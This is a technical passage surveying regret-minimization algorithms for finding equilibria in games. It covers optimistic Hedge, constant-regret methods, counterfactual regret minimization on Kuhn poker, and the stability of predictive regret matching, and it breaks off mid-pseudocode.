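Averaging each driver's strategy separately loses the coordination between them. Each average is "go half the time", so two drivers who follow them independently crash in a quarter of the rounds. Each then earns −1/2 on average and could gain 1/2 by always waiting. A solver must therefore return the average of the joint play, for example by storing every round's strategies and drawing one round at random for all players.

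The CCE gap is the most that any player could gain by switching to a fixed action. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, states the standard identity for averaged joint play:

CCE gap = max over players i of Rᵢ(T)/T.

In a zero-sum game, the sum of the players' regrets determines the duality gap. With more players or without zero-sum payoffs, the equilibrium gap depends only on the largest individual regret, which another player's negative regret can't offset.

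A CCE can be a poor prediction of sensible play. The joint play in the earlier rock-paper-scissors cycle averages to a CCE, because every fixed action would also have earned 0. But a player who knew that the current round was a "rock" round would switch to paper. In a correlated equilibrium, no such switch would help. Reaching one requires low swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret.

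### Why the zero-sum proof fails

With N players and a small enough step size, the RVU bounds of an optimistic method still add up to

R₁ + … + R_N ≤ C − cP,

where P is the total squared movement of all players, and C and c don't depend on T. In a zero-sum game the left-hand side is never negative, so P can't exceed C/c. The drivers who take turns each have a regret of −T/2, which makes the sum −T. When the sum can fall that far, the inequality allows P to grow in proportion to T. One player could also have a large positive regret while the others' negative regrets keep the sum small.

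Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore used a small step size η in 2015. Each strategy moves by at most order η per round, so a player's payoffs change by at most order Nη as the opponents move. With n actions per player, the RVU bound becomes (ln n)/η plus a term of order N²η³T. Setting η to order 1/(√N · T^(1/4)) then limits each player's regret to order √N · ln n · T^(1/4). In 2020, Chen and Peng reduced the exponent of T to 1/6 for two players.

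In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich proved a regret bound of order N ln n (log T)⁴ for optimistic Hedge. They studied repeated differences of the payoff sequence (the change from one round to the next, the change in that change, and so on). In self-play, the difference of order k shrinks roughly like (Nη)ᵏ, so the payoffs change smoothly and the last payoff vector predicts the next one well. The improvement over √T is mostly theoretical because, ignoring all other factors, (ln T)⁴ is smaller than √T only after about 200 billion rounds.

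In 2022, Anagnostides and colleagues proved a bound on swap regret that grows as log T, and Farina and colleagues proved one of order Nn log T on ordinary individual regret. Farina and colleagues used a technique called lifting to repair the broken step in the zero-sum proof. The learner chooses a vector whose entries sum to at most 1, then rescales it to sum to exactly 1 before playing it. It measures every payoff relative to what it earned in that round, so the strategy it played always scores zero. The zero vector is now one of the fixed choices to compare against, and its total score is 0, so regret in the enlarged space is max(Rᵢ, 0). Because this can't be negative, the players' prediction errors once again limit their movement.

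Cautious optimism, which Soleymani and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces a player's step size when that player's regret is very negative. Such a player is outperforming every fixed action, so it can learn more slowly, which makes it easier for the others to predict. The resulting regret bound is of order N (ln n)² log T.

### Constant regret from higher-order prediction

Two groups then independently removed the dependence on T. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) introduced ECHO-OFTRL, and *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) introduced HOOD. Both algorithms are lifted versions of optimistic FTRL that use an entropy-based regularizer and replace the usual prediction with a higher-order one.

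Suppose an action's last three payoffs were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Ordinary optimism predicts 0.3 again, and its error is the change in payoff from one round to the next. Linear extrapolation predicts 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and its error is the change in that change. In general, the error of a prediction of order k is the k-th difference of the payoffs.

The required order of differences depends on the number of players. A player's payoffs change only when an opponent moves, and the opponent's movement is roughly η times that opponent's own payoffs. Taking another difference replaces those payoffs with their changes, which depend on another player's movement and add another factor of η. If this chain returns to a player already in it, the negative term for that player's movement in the regret bound offsets the error. Once the chain includes all N players, the next step must repeat one, so Abbadi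 and colleagues need differences of order N + 1.

Plain extrapolation of that order is unstable. If payoffs alternate between 1 and −1, their first differences have size 2, their second differences have size 4, and the size doubles with each further difference. Both algorithms prevent this by discounting.

ECHO-OFTRL keeps N moving averages for each action. The first tracks the payoffs, each later one tracks the error remaining after the earlier ones, and the prediction is their sum. Each update gives the old average a weight of 1 − 1/N. With ten players, this lowers the worst-case amplification of an oscillation from 1,024 to about 1.7.

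HOOD computes its prediction mₜ directly from the last N + 1 payoff vectors and the last N + 1 predictions:

mₜ = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · C(N+1, k) · [(1 − δᵏ) gₜ₋ₖ + δᵏ mₜ₋ₖ], for k = 1, …, N + 1.

Here C(N+1, k) is the binomial coefficient, g is the payoff vector relative to what the player earned, and δ = N/(N + 1). Setting δ to 0 would give plain extrapolation.

If every player uses HOOD with step size 1/(60(N + 1)³) and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, each player's regret is at most

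45(N + 1)³ · (16 + 4 ln n + (ln n)²)

after any number of rounds. For ECHO-OFTRL and payoffs between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that the players' positive regrets add up to at most

2¹¹² · N²¹ · (1 + ln(n + 1))⁴.

They did not try to optimize the exponents. Both theorems require every player to observe exact expected payoffs.

### Simpler algorithms

Higher-order prediction turned out to be unnecessary. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) obtains a much smaller constant with a form of regret matching whose prediction uses only the last payoff vector. The algorithm, MORM, gives each action a positive weight that increases with its accumulated regret, then multiplies that weight by 1 + 4ηu, where u is how much more the action would have earned than the player did in the last round. PRM+ instead adds its prediction to the accumulated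 regrets. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's regret under MORM is at most 96√N (2 + ln n). The analysis doesn't need lifting because it tracks a quantity that is never negative.

Ha proved in September 2026 that even plain optimistic Hedge has bounded regret if the step is small enough. The proof shows that a suitable step size and constant exist for each number of players N and actions n, but it doesn't give the size of the constant. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) showed that with two players, a step of order 1/n keeps regret at order n ln n, but with three players and the same step, regret grows in proportion to T in some games once n is large.

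In their construction, two players cycle forever, and a third player's payoffs depend on the cycle. Suppose one of the third player's actions pays 1, 0, −1, 0 repeatedly and the other always pays 0. Optimistic Hedge with step 1/2 plays both actions with equal probability when the first pays 1, so it earns 0.5. Two rounds later, when that action pays −1, its running total is still positive, so the algorithm plays it with probability 0.62 and loses 0.62. The algorithm therefore loses 0.12 every four rounds, while always playing either action would break even.

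Players who take small steps can't normally cycle that fast. Dagan and colleagues make it possible by dividing the first two players' actions into blocks of eight, with each block driving the next at twice its own speed. Halving the step size slows the first block, but adding one more block makes up for it. The construction fails only if the step size η is exponentially small in n, and then the regret from learning slowly, (ln n)/η, is exponentially large.

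This doesn't contradict the logarithmic bounds. When the step size is small, any linear growth of regret in T is extremely slow, so a step size of order 1/(√N log T) still keeps each player's regret at order √N ln n log T.

Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, avoid the exponential constant by combining optimistic Hedge with cautious step sizes. Their algorithm, CAOH, uses the step

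η = 1/√(β² + (R̂/Λ)²), with β = 128√N and Λ = 16(1 + ln n).

R̂ is the player's regret against the best fixed strategy after an entropy penalty, so a player who is far ahead slows down. For payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's regret is at most 5,120√N ln n. If R̂ is replaced with ordinary regret, the algorithm can have regret proportional to T. Ha and Luo arrived at the algorithm in discussions with ChatGPT 6 Pro, which also generated the initial proof.

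### Do the constants matter in practice?

The table compares the guarantees of the new algorithms with that of plain Hedge for a game with three players, 10 actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. All the guarantees are rescaled to this payoff range.

| Algorithm | Bound on each player's regret | Rounds that guarantee a CCE gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 2.1√T | 4.6 million |
| MORM | 1,430 | 1.4 million |
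| CAOH | 40,800 | 41 million |
| HOOD | 87,900 | 88 million |
| ECHO-OFTRL | 1.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁹ |

MORM has a better guarantee than Hedge after about 445,000 rounds, so its constant is small enough for the guarantee to be useful when the target is high accuracy. HOOD's guarantee becomes better than Hedge's only after about 1.7 billion rounds. The ECHO-OFTRL guarantee proves that regret need not grow with T, but it has no practical use. Its prescribed step size in this example is about 10⁻⁴³, so after a trillion rounds the players would still choose each of their actions with almost equal probability.

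There is little evidence of how the new algorithms perform on ordinary games. Ha and Luo measured regret in games they designed to be hard for optimistic Hedge. Optimistic Hedge's regret leveled off at values that grew exponentially with the number of players or actions, while CAOH's regret stayed far lower. However, they ran optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size of 4, much larger than the step sizes for which anyone has proved bounded regret.

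A game of this size also doesn't need a learning algorithm, because it has only 1,000 possible outcomes and linear programming can find an exact CCE in time polynomial in that number. Sequential games usually have tables of outcomes too large for this. CAOH can be implemented efficiently for them because it keeps the exponential weights of Hedge, but it is not clear whether MORM can.

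## What happens to the two rates in games with many moves and hidden information?

Both rates hold in sequential games, but for different algorithms. CFR, which runs a separate learner at every information set, guarantees 1/√T, while optimistic methods that treat a player's whole strategy as a single vector guarantee 1/T. Versions of CFR can also reach 1/T, but the known proofs require an extra condition on the game.

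Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to show both approaches. Each player pays 1 into the pot and receives one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 checks or bets 1. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 checks or bets 1, and if player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. Player 1 has six information sets: for each card, the first decision and the response to a bet after checking. Player 2 also has six but makes only one decision per game.

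### One learner per information set

CFR has to give each local learner a payoff for every action, even though the game continues after that action. It uses the action's counterfactual value, which is a weighted sum of the player's expected payoffs after taking the action at each position in the information set. CFR weights each position by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to it if the player were trying to get there. The expected payoffs assume that the player's later choices follow the current strategy.

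Suppose both players choose every action with probability 1/2. Player 1 holds the queen and checks, and player 2 bets. There are two possible positions, because player 2 holds either the jack or the king. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 2 bets half the time, so each position has weight 1/12. Folding loses 1 in both positions, so its counterfactual value is −1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its value is 0. Player 1's current strategy mixes the two actions evenly and is worth −1/12.

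That −1/12 is also the value of checking at the first decision, because the games in which both players check cancel out. Betting is worth 1/6. The current strategy is therefore worth 1/24 at the first decision, and the regrets for this round are:

| Decision with the queen | Action | Counterfactual value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Check | −1/12 | −1/8 |
| First | Bet | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| After a check and a bet | Fold | −1/6 | −1/12 |
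| After a check and a bet | Call | 0 | 1/12 |

The local regrets determine the regret of the whole strategy. For a fixed comparison strategy, let r\*(I) be the probability that its own actions lead to information set I. Then

total regret against that strategy ≤ Σ_I r\*(I) · R_I(T),

where R_I(T) is the local learner's regret against its best fixed action. To see why, replace the player's current choices with those of the comparison strategy, starting with the earliest decision. When the choice at I changes, later play still follows the current strategy, which is exactly what the counterfactual values assume. The new strategy reaches I with probability r\*(I), so the payoff changes by r\*(I) times the local regret for the new choice. That regret is at most R_I(T).

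For example, a player who always checks the queen and then calls earns 0, which is 1/24 less than the current strategy earns. Switching the first decision to a check changes the payoff by −1/8, and switching the response to a call adds 1/12, which together give the same difference of −1/24.

### The 1/√T bound for CFR

The decomposition holds for any local learner. Zinkevich and colleagues used regret matching. If the payoffs of the game have range Δ, the counterfactual values at an information set also differ by at most Δ, because the weights of its positions add up to at most 1. The right-angle argument for regret matching then bounds each local regret by Δ√(|A|T), where |A| is the largest number of actions at any information set. No factor r\*(I) exceeds 1, so adding the local bounds gives

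Regret(T) ≤ Δ · |𝓘| · √(|A|T),

where |𝓘| is the player's number of information sets. Dividing both players' regrets by T gives the 1/√T bound on the gap.

In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4 and each player has six information sets with two actions each. Each player's regret is at most about 34√T, so guaranteeing a gap of 0.001 takes 4.6 billion iterations. But a player holds any particular card only a third of the time, so the counterfactual values have a range of at most 4/3, and 510 million iterations are enough to guarantee the same gap.

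The factor |𝓘| makes the bound useless in large games such as heads-up limit hold'em, which CFR+ essentially solved in 1,579 iterations. But the exponent of T can't be better in the worst case than the local learner's, because a matrix game is a sequential game with one information set per player.

### One optimistic learner for the whole treeplex

The second approach applies optimistic FTRL or OMD to sequence-form strategies. For the queen, player 1's strategy consists of four weights. A player who checks with probability 0.8 and then calls a bet with probability 1/4 has these weights:

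- check: 0.8
- bet: 0.2
- check, then fold: 0.6
- check, then call: 0.2

The first two weights add up to 1, and the last two add up to the weight of checking. The weights for all three cards form a vector with 12 entries, and the set of all such vectors is a treeplex. In *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) build this treeplex from six sets of probability distributions. They attach each response below "check" by scaling it by the weight of checking, then place the weights for the three cards side by side.

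An optimistic method also needs a regularizer for this set. With the ordinary squared length, every update would require a costly projection onto the treeplex. Hoda and colleagues introduced dilated regularizers in 2010 to avoid this:

ψ(x) = Σ_I α_I · x_p(I) · ψ_I(x_I / x_p(I)).

Here x_I holds the weights of the actions at I, and x_p(I) is the weight of the player's last action before I, or 1 if there was none. Dividing x_I by x_p(I) gives the action probabilities at I. The local regularizer ψ_I can be the entropy or the squared length, and α_I is a positive constant.

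The distance D that OMD uses splits into local distances in the same way, so the algorithm can update one information set at a time, starting with the last decisions. Suppose ψ_I is the entropy and the step size and all the α_I are 1. In the queen example, Hedge's formula raises the probability of calling from 0.5 to 0.54. The maximum of the local objective, which is the new expected payoff minus the penalty for moving, is

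ln(½e^(−1/6) + ½) ≈ −0.080.

The algorithm uses this value as the payoff of checking when it updates the first decision, which raises the probability of betting to 0.56. CFR would instead have used −1/12 (about −0.083), the value of the response before its update.

Farina and colleagues proved in their 2019 work on dilated regularizers that OMD and optimistic OMD on a treeplex both reduce to local learners in this way. FTRL does not, because it recalculates all past payoffs using the newest strategy at later decisions, so no local learner could have received the right payoffs at the time.

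### The 1/T theorem and its constant

The cancellation argument from matrix games also works on treeplexes, because payoffs are still linear in each player's strategy and the sum of regrets is still non-negative. Let ‖A‖ be the operator norm of A, and let Ω₁ and Ω₂ be the ranges of the two regularizers. With step size 1/(2‖A‖), optimistic FTRL has

gap ≤ 2‖A‖(Ω₁ + Ω₂)/T,

apart from a first-round term that doesn't affect the rate. Farina and colleagues proved this for every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, with no condition on the equilibrium.

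The tree affects the constant because the regret bound requires a strongly convex regularizer. Changing an early decision changes the weights of all the sequences that follow it, so the regularizer must penalize early changes more. For squared-length regularizers, Farina and colleagues give a recursive rule for the constants. Each information set's constant is 2 plus twice the sum of the constants for the information sets that can come next, using the action that makes this sum largest. In Kuhn poker, the constant is 2 for responses and 6 for first decisions. With ten decisions in a row, the first has a constant of 2,046. These constants scale up the regularizer's range and therefore the bound on the gap.

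In *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2021) later removed a factor exponential in the depth of the tree by applying a weighted entropy directly to the sequence weights. They chose its coefficients so that it equals a dilated entropy on the treeplex, which keeps the updates fast. They also extended the construction to certain correlated equilibria and to teams that coordinate before play, again with a 1/T rate.

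*On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) showed that the simplest choice, setting every α_I to 1, is nearly the best. It compared regularizers by the ratio of range to strong convexity. A smaller ratio gives a better guarantee. In the table, D is the depth of the player's decision tree and |A| is the largest number of actions. M is the largest number of sequences, including the empty one, that a deterministic strategy can use. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, D is 2 and M is 7.

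| Regularizer | Growth of the ratio | Player 1 in Kuhn poker, without constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Dilated entropy, earlier analysis by Kroer and colleagues | 2ᴰ M² log₂ \|A\| | 196 |
| Weighted entropy of Farina and colleagues (2021) | M² log₂ \|A\| | 49 |
| Dilated entropy with every α_I = 1 | ln(number of deterministic strategies) | 3.3 |

The last figure is ln 27. With each of the three cards, player 1 can bet, check and then fold, or check and then call, which makes 3³ = 27 deterministic strategies. This count ignores choices that the player's own earlier actions rule out. Fan and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret, which implies that no regularizer can improve on this ratio by more than logarithmic factors.

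The logarithm appears because OMD with this regularizer produces the same strategies as Hedge run on a list of all the deterministic strategies. In the queen example, an even mixture at both decisions gives "bet" a weight of 1/2 and the two checking strategies 1/4 each. The payoffs of these three strategies are 1/6, −1/6 and 0. One Hedge step with step size 1 raises the weight of betting to 0.56, the same figure as before. Kernelized OMWU computes the strategies of optimistic Hedge without writing out the list, in time proportional to the size of the tree.

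The guarantee for optimistic Hedge in matrix games therefore applies, with deterministic strategies in place of actions. Player 2 has 64 of them in Kuhn poker, and payoffs lie between −2 and 2, so the sum of regrets is at most

2 · [2(ln 27 + ln 64) + 1] ≈ 31.8.

About 32,000 rounds are enough to guarantee a gap of 0.001, compared with 510 million for CFR. The constant stays moderate in bigger games because it depends on the logarithm of the number of deterministic strategies. Leduc hold'em has more than 10⁸⁶ of them, but the natural logarithm of 10⁸⁶ is only 198. Despite their much better guarantee, these methods were not faster than CFR's best variants on most large benchmarks.

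### Why optimistic learners inside CFR can lose the 1/T rate

Replacing each regret-matching learner in CFR with an optimistic one preserves the regret decomposition, but the proof of the 1/T rate no longer applies.

One problem is that a local learner's payoffs depend on the player's own later choices. In the queen example, checking is worth −1/12 when player 1 calls a bet half the time and 0 when player 1 always calls. If player 1 switches between these responses from one round to the next, the learner at the first decision mispredicts the value of checking by 1/12, even if the opponent's strategy stays the same. Liu and colleagues describe each local learner as operating in a changing environment that it doesn't fully control.

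A solver can remove this error by choosing the later strategies first, then predicting the value of checking from the player's new response and the opponent's last strategy. *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Farina, Brown and colleagues, 2019) uses predictions of this kind.

The cancellation can still fail in CFR. In a matrix game, the credit for each player's movement offsets the opponent's prediction errors. In CFR, the decomposition multiplies the credit at each information set by r\*(I), where r\* now belongs to the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If that strategy always bets the king, r\*(I) is zero at the information set where player 1 responds after checking a king. Movement there earns no credit, but it can still change player 2's payoffs because player 1's current strategy may sometimes check a king.

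### A guarantee of T^(−3/4)

Farina and colleagues obtained an intermediate rate without using the credits. They require each player's strategy to move by at most κ per round and to have a regret bound of the form

Regret(T) ≤ α/κ + βκ Σₜ ‖uₜ − mₜ‖²,

where mₜ is the prediction of the payoff vector uₜ. If the prediction is the last payoff vector, its error is at most ‖A‖κ, because the opponent also moves by at most κ. The bound becomes α/κ + β‖A‖²κ³T. Choosing κ of order T^(−1/4) makes both terms of order T^(1/4), so the gap shrinks like T^(−3/4). At this rate, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 22 times as many iterations.

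The difficult part of the proof is dividing the limit κ among the local learners so that their combined movement stays below it. The limit shrinks at every branching, so learners deeper in the tree must move more slowly. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, the rule limits movement to about κ/14 per round at each first decision and about κ/28 at each response. The limits are far smaller in a large tree, and in the two larger poker endgames that Farina and colleagues tested, the prescribed steps were too small for the algorithm to make much progress.

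Liu and colleagues reached the same T^(−3/4) rate without setting these limits by hand. In their algorithm, Reg-CFR, each local learner shortens its steps according to how much its own payoffs have changed so far. Adding a small regularizer to the payoffs also gives a guarantee for the best iterate, but only of order T^(−1/4).

They proved the full 1/T rate for perturbed games, in which players must give every action a probability of at least some γ > 0. A player then reaches an information set that follows k of their own actions with probability at least γᵏ, so r\*(I) can never be zero. But players must also sometimes choose bad actions. If γ is 0.01, player 1 in Kuhn poker must fold a king to a bet at least 1% of the time, although calling always wins. The solution is an equilibrium of the perturbed game and generally has a positive gap in the original one. A smaller γ reduces that gap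 but also allows smaller factors r\*(I). After five of the player's own actions, a γ of 0.01 guarantees a reach probability of only 10⁻¹⁰.

### When CFR achieves 1/T in the original game

Zhang and colleagues replaced the restriction on strategies with a condition on the equilibrium. Take any Nash equilibrium, and let w_I be the probability that the equilibrium strategy of the player who acts at I leads there, counting only that player's own actions. The row player's equilibrium strategy earns at least v in every round, and the column player's gives up at most v. The two players' total regret against these strategies is therefore never negative, and the decomposition gives

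Σ_I w_I · R_I(T) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers both players' information sets. This is an example of what Zhang and colleagues call the weighted Minty condition, provided that every w_I is positive. In that case the equilibrium has "full reach".

The inequality does the same job as the non-negative sum of regrets in a matrix game. Zhang and colleagues use local learners, variants of regret matching and optimistic gradient steps, whose regret bounds have the form

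R_I(T) ≤ C√(1 + P) − βP_I,

where P_I is the squared movement at I, and P is the total over all information sets. Multiplying each bound by w_I and adding them up gives an expression that can't be negative. But the positive part grows only like √P, while the credits grow in proportion to P if every weight is positive. P must therefore stay below some constant. Every local regret is then bounded, and the gap of the average strategies shrinks like 1/T.

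The weights aren't available in advance, because they come from the equilibrium the solver is computing. A scale-invariant local learner works without them, because multiplying its payoffs by w_I would turn the weighted sum into an ordinary one without changing the strategies it plays. An algorithm whose step sizes had to be matched to the weights could not be used this way.

The condition requires only one equilibrium with full reach, and that equilibrium need not use every action. All strategies have full reach in matrix games and in Bayesian games, where each player receives some private information and acts once. The condition also holds in any game with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability.

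Kuhn poker has no equilibrium of that last kind, because player 1 never bets the queen in equilibrium, but it does have one in which player 1 always checks first. This strategy reaches all six of player 1's information sets, and player 2 acts only once, so every w_I equals 1. In another equilibrium, player 1 always bets the king, so the weight of the later response with that card is zero. The proof still works because it can use the first equilibrium.

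A change to the rules can make the condition fail. Suppose player 1 must pay player 2 a fee of 5 for checking. Player 1's best result after a check is then −3, which is worse than the worst result after a bet, −2. In every equilibrium, player 1 always bets, and the three responses after a check have weight zero. A programmer could delete the checks from this game, but in a large game it is usually hard to tell in advance which actions are never played in equilibrium.

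Even when an equilibrium has full reach, the constant grows with the inverse of the smallest weight, and Zhang and colleagues do not bound the constant by a polynomial in the size of the game. If every equilibrium requires a player to take five actions of probability 0.01 to reach some information set, the smallest weight is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The 1/T guarantee might then improve on the 1/√T guarantee only after more iterations than anyone could run. The bounds for optimistic methods that treat the treeplex as a whole do not depend on the inverse of this weight.

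The first 1/T result for regret matching in this setting needed two payoff evaluations per player in each round. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, proved the same rate for a version that predicts with the last payoffs and needs only one evaluation, with either simultaneous or alternating updates. They also proved that the gap of the current strategies goes to zero. Their theorems for sequential games still require a full-reach equilibrium, and they leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough. The proofs' need for this condition doesn't show that CFR is slow in games without such an equilibrium, where the T^(−3/4) guarantees still apply.

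## Why did regret matching lack the fast rate, and how was it obtained?

The standard proof of the 1/T rate requires strategies that change gradually, but regret matching can change its strategy completely in a single round when its vector of accumulated regrets is short. Researchers obtained the 1/T rate by keeping this vector long enough, first with step sizes that the user has to tune and later without them.

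### PRM+ and Blackwell approachability

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, introduced PRM+. It keeps the same totals R as RM+, but it adds the last round's regret vector once more before choosing a strategy:

```
x ← max(R + r, 0), divided by its sum     (r is from the last round)
play x and observe the payoff vector u
r ← u − (x·u)                             (subtracted from every entry)
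R ← max(R + r, 0)
```

Regret matching was derived from a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956 about games with vector payoffs. The player in such a game tries to bring the average payoff vector into a target set, whatever the opponent does. Regret minimization becomes a Blackwell game when the payoff is the regret vector r and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. If the average regret vector approaches that set, any positive average regret for a fixed action shrinks to zero.

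In each round, Blackwell's method chooses a direction θ and then a strategy that prevents the payoff vector from pointing that way. When the payoff vectors are regret vectors, playing in proportion to θ is enough, because it makes the regret vector r perpendicular to θ, by the right-angle argument used earlier for regret matching. Choosing θ is itself an online learning problem, in which the payoff vectors are the regret vectors and θ can be any vector without negative entries. With the squared-length regularizer, choosing θ with FTRL gives RM, choosing it with OMD gives RM+, and choosing it with optimistic OMD gives PRM+. The step size cancels in all three.

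PRM+ inherits a regret bound from optimistic OMD:

Regret(T) ≤ √(2 Σₜ ‖rₜ − rₜ₋₁‖²),

where lengths in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. If the regret vectors settled down quickly enough in self-play, the sum would stay bounded and the gap would shrink like 1/T. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm left open whether this happens, or whether PRM+'s "less stable updates" prevent it.

### Why the cancellation fails

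The bound for optimistic OMD also subtracts a term that grows with movement between rounds, and the 1/T proof for optimistic Hedge relies on this term. For PRM+, however, the term depends on how far the vector of totals moves, while the opponent's prediction errors depend on how far the strategy moves.

Suppose the totals used to choose the strategy change from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001). The player switches completely from one action to the other, but the vector of totals moves by only 0.0014, so the credit is tiny. If the totals instead change from (1000, 1000) to (1001, 999), the vector moves a thousand times as far, but the probability of the first action rises only from 0.5 to 0.5005.

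In 2023, Farina and colleagues proved that if the n totals add up to at least L, the strategy moves at most √n/L times as far as the vector of totals. The strategy can therefore swing widely only when their sum is small, and then the player's own regret is small too. The swings don't hurt that player, but the opponent has to predict payoffs that keep changing.

A second difficulty is that a regret vector measures payoffs relative to what the player earned. When a player's strategy changes sharply, that player's own regret vector changes too, so PRM+ can mispredict it even if the opponent keeps the same strategy.

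Farina and colleagues also proved that some payoff sequences make the strategies of RM+ and PRM+ swing in every round. For RM+, let the second action always pay 0 and the first pay −2, 1, −2, 2, −4, 4 and so on. The totals are then (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 2), (0, 4), and the strategy alternates between an even mixture and the second action alone. The payoffs must keep doubling to maintain the swings. If we rescale 100 rounds of this sequence to fit between −1 and 1, the first payoff is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ in size. The theorem shows that neither algorithm is guaranteed to be stable, but it doesn't show that such payoffs arise in self-play.

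### The 3 × 3 counterexample

The evidence from self-play comes from this game, in which the row player maximizes:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Its only equilibrium is x = (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) and y = (1/3, 5/12, 1/4), with value 1/4. Every row earns 1/4 when the column player is at equilibrium, so the row player's regrets in each round are tiny when the column player is very close to it. If the row player's regret totals are also tiny, a single round can reverse their order.

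By contrast, such a switch greatly changes the column player's losses. If the row player moves from row 1 to row 2, the column player's loss falls from 3 to 0 in column 1 and rises from 0 to 3 in column 2.

This matches what Farina and colleagues observed with PRM+. In the last 100 rounds, the row player's strategy changed rapidly in a repeating pattern, while the column player's barely moved. The row player's regret stayed near zero, and the column player's grew roughly like √T. The regret bound for PRM+ allows this growth because, when prediction errors don't shrink, the sum of their squares grows in proportion to T. In this run, mentioned earlier, the duality gap shrank at a rate close to 1/√T.

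RM+ was about as slow in this game even though both players' strategies were stable, so the swings can't explain its slowness. Farina and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a prediction. So a stable version of regret matching also needs predictions to be fast.

The instability theorem and the limit on strategy movement are proved, but the 1/√T rate in this game is only a numerical finding. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that PRM+ can converge at a rate of Ω(T^(−1/2)), the usual notation for a proved lower bound, but in the main text they report finding the rate "numerically".

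### The first repairs

Farina and colleagues proposed several ways to keep the totals away from zero. The simplest, Stable PRM+, starts every total at 1 and restarts whenever all of them have fallen to 1 or below. Restarting does not harm the player, because by then its regret against every action since the last restart is zero or negative. With a step size of order T^(−1/4), each player's regret is of order T^(1/4), so the gap shrinks like T^(−3/4). The proof does not give a constant bound on the sum of regrets, because the players restart at different times and each restart makes the totals jump.

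Smooth PRM+ removes the jumps by keeping the sum of the totals from falling below 1. If an update would take the sum below 1, the algorithm moves the totals to the nearest vector whose entries add up to at least 1. The strategy can then move at most √n times as far as the totals, so the negative term in the regret bound for movement of the totals also covers movement of the strategy. With a small enough step size, the two players' bounds cancel as they do for optimistic Hedge, and the gap shrinks like 1/T. Extra-gradient RM+ (ExRM+) uses the same restriction but takes a trial step first, like mirror-prox. It also has a 1/T guarantee but needs two payoff evaluations per player in each round.

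These guarantees depend on a step size, which RM+ and PRM+ don't have. In ExRM+, the prescribed step is

η = 1/(√12 · ‖A‖ · n),

where ‖A‖ is the operator norm and n is the larger number of actions. In a 10 × 10 game with payoffs between −1 and 1, ‖A‖ can be 10, which makes the step about 0.003. The bound on the gap is then about 312/T, compared with 10.2/T for optimistic Hedge. The repaired methods also lose scale invariance, because the totals have a fixed minimum while the payoffs can have any scale.

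In practice, larger steps work better. For the 3 × 3 game, the formula gives a step of 0.016, but Farina and colleagues used 0.1. The repaired methods then converged at a rate of about T^(−2). This doesn't contradict the 1/T limit for averaged play, because that limit applies to equally weighted averages and the experiment gave later rounds more weight. On random 30 × 40 games, Stable and Smooth PRM+ performed about as well as PRM+ at all three step sizes tested, from 0.1 to 10. ExRM+ was more sensitive to step size and sometimes did no better than RM+.

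For sequential games, which were harder, Farina and colleagues tested a related method that computes each new strategy through repeated trial steps. In games with tens of thousands of sequences, the step size from the theory was too small to be practical, and with a large fixed step size the trial steps often failed to converge. A version with a single trial step and a tuned step size no longer had the guarantee, but it beat predictive CFR in some, though not all, of the four games.

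### A regret vector that never gets shorter

Zhang and colleagues removed the tuned step size by treating the length of the regret vector as the inverse of a step size. When the totals are large compared with one round's regrets, the RM+ update is approximately

xₜ₊₁ ≈ max(xₜ + rₜ/Lₜ, 0),

where Lₜ is the sum of the totals. If the totals add up to 100, a regret vector of (1, −1) shifts about 0.01 of probability from the second action to the first. A shrinking vector means a growing step.

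Under RM+, the accumulated regret vector R never gets shorter. Each iteration's regret vector r is perpendicular to R, so adding r can't shorten R, and setting negative entries to zero afterward can't make R shorter than it was before the update. PRM+ chooses its strategy from R plus a prediction, so r is no longer guaranteed to be perpendicular to R.

Suppose the regret totals are (1, 2), and in the last round the player chose the first action when the payoffs were (−1, 1). PRM+ adds the last regret vector, (0, 2), and plays in proportion to (1, 4). If the next payoffs are (0, 1), the player earns 0.8, and the new regret vector is (−0.8, 0.2). The totals become (0.2, 2.2), and the length of the vector of totals falls from 2.236 to 2.209. The player correctly predicted that the second action would be better, so most of the regret for the first action disappeared. Good predictions can therefore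 shorten the vector of totals, which increases the step and makes the player harder to predict.

The new method, IR-PRM+ (for "increasing regret"), subtracts a number γ from every entry after adding the predicted payoffs m. It chooses γ so that the length doesn't change:

```
choose γ so that max(R + m − γ, 0) is as long as R
Q ← R + m − γ
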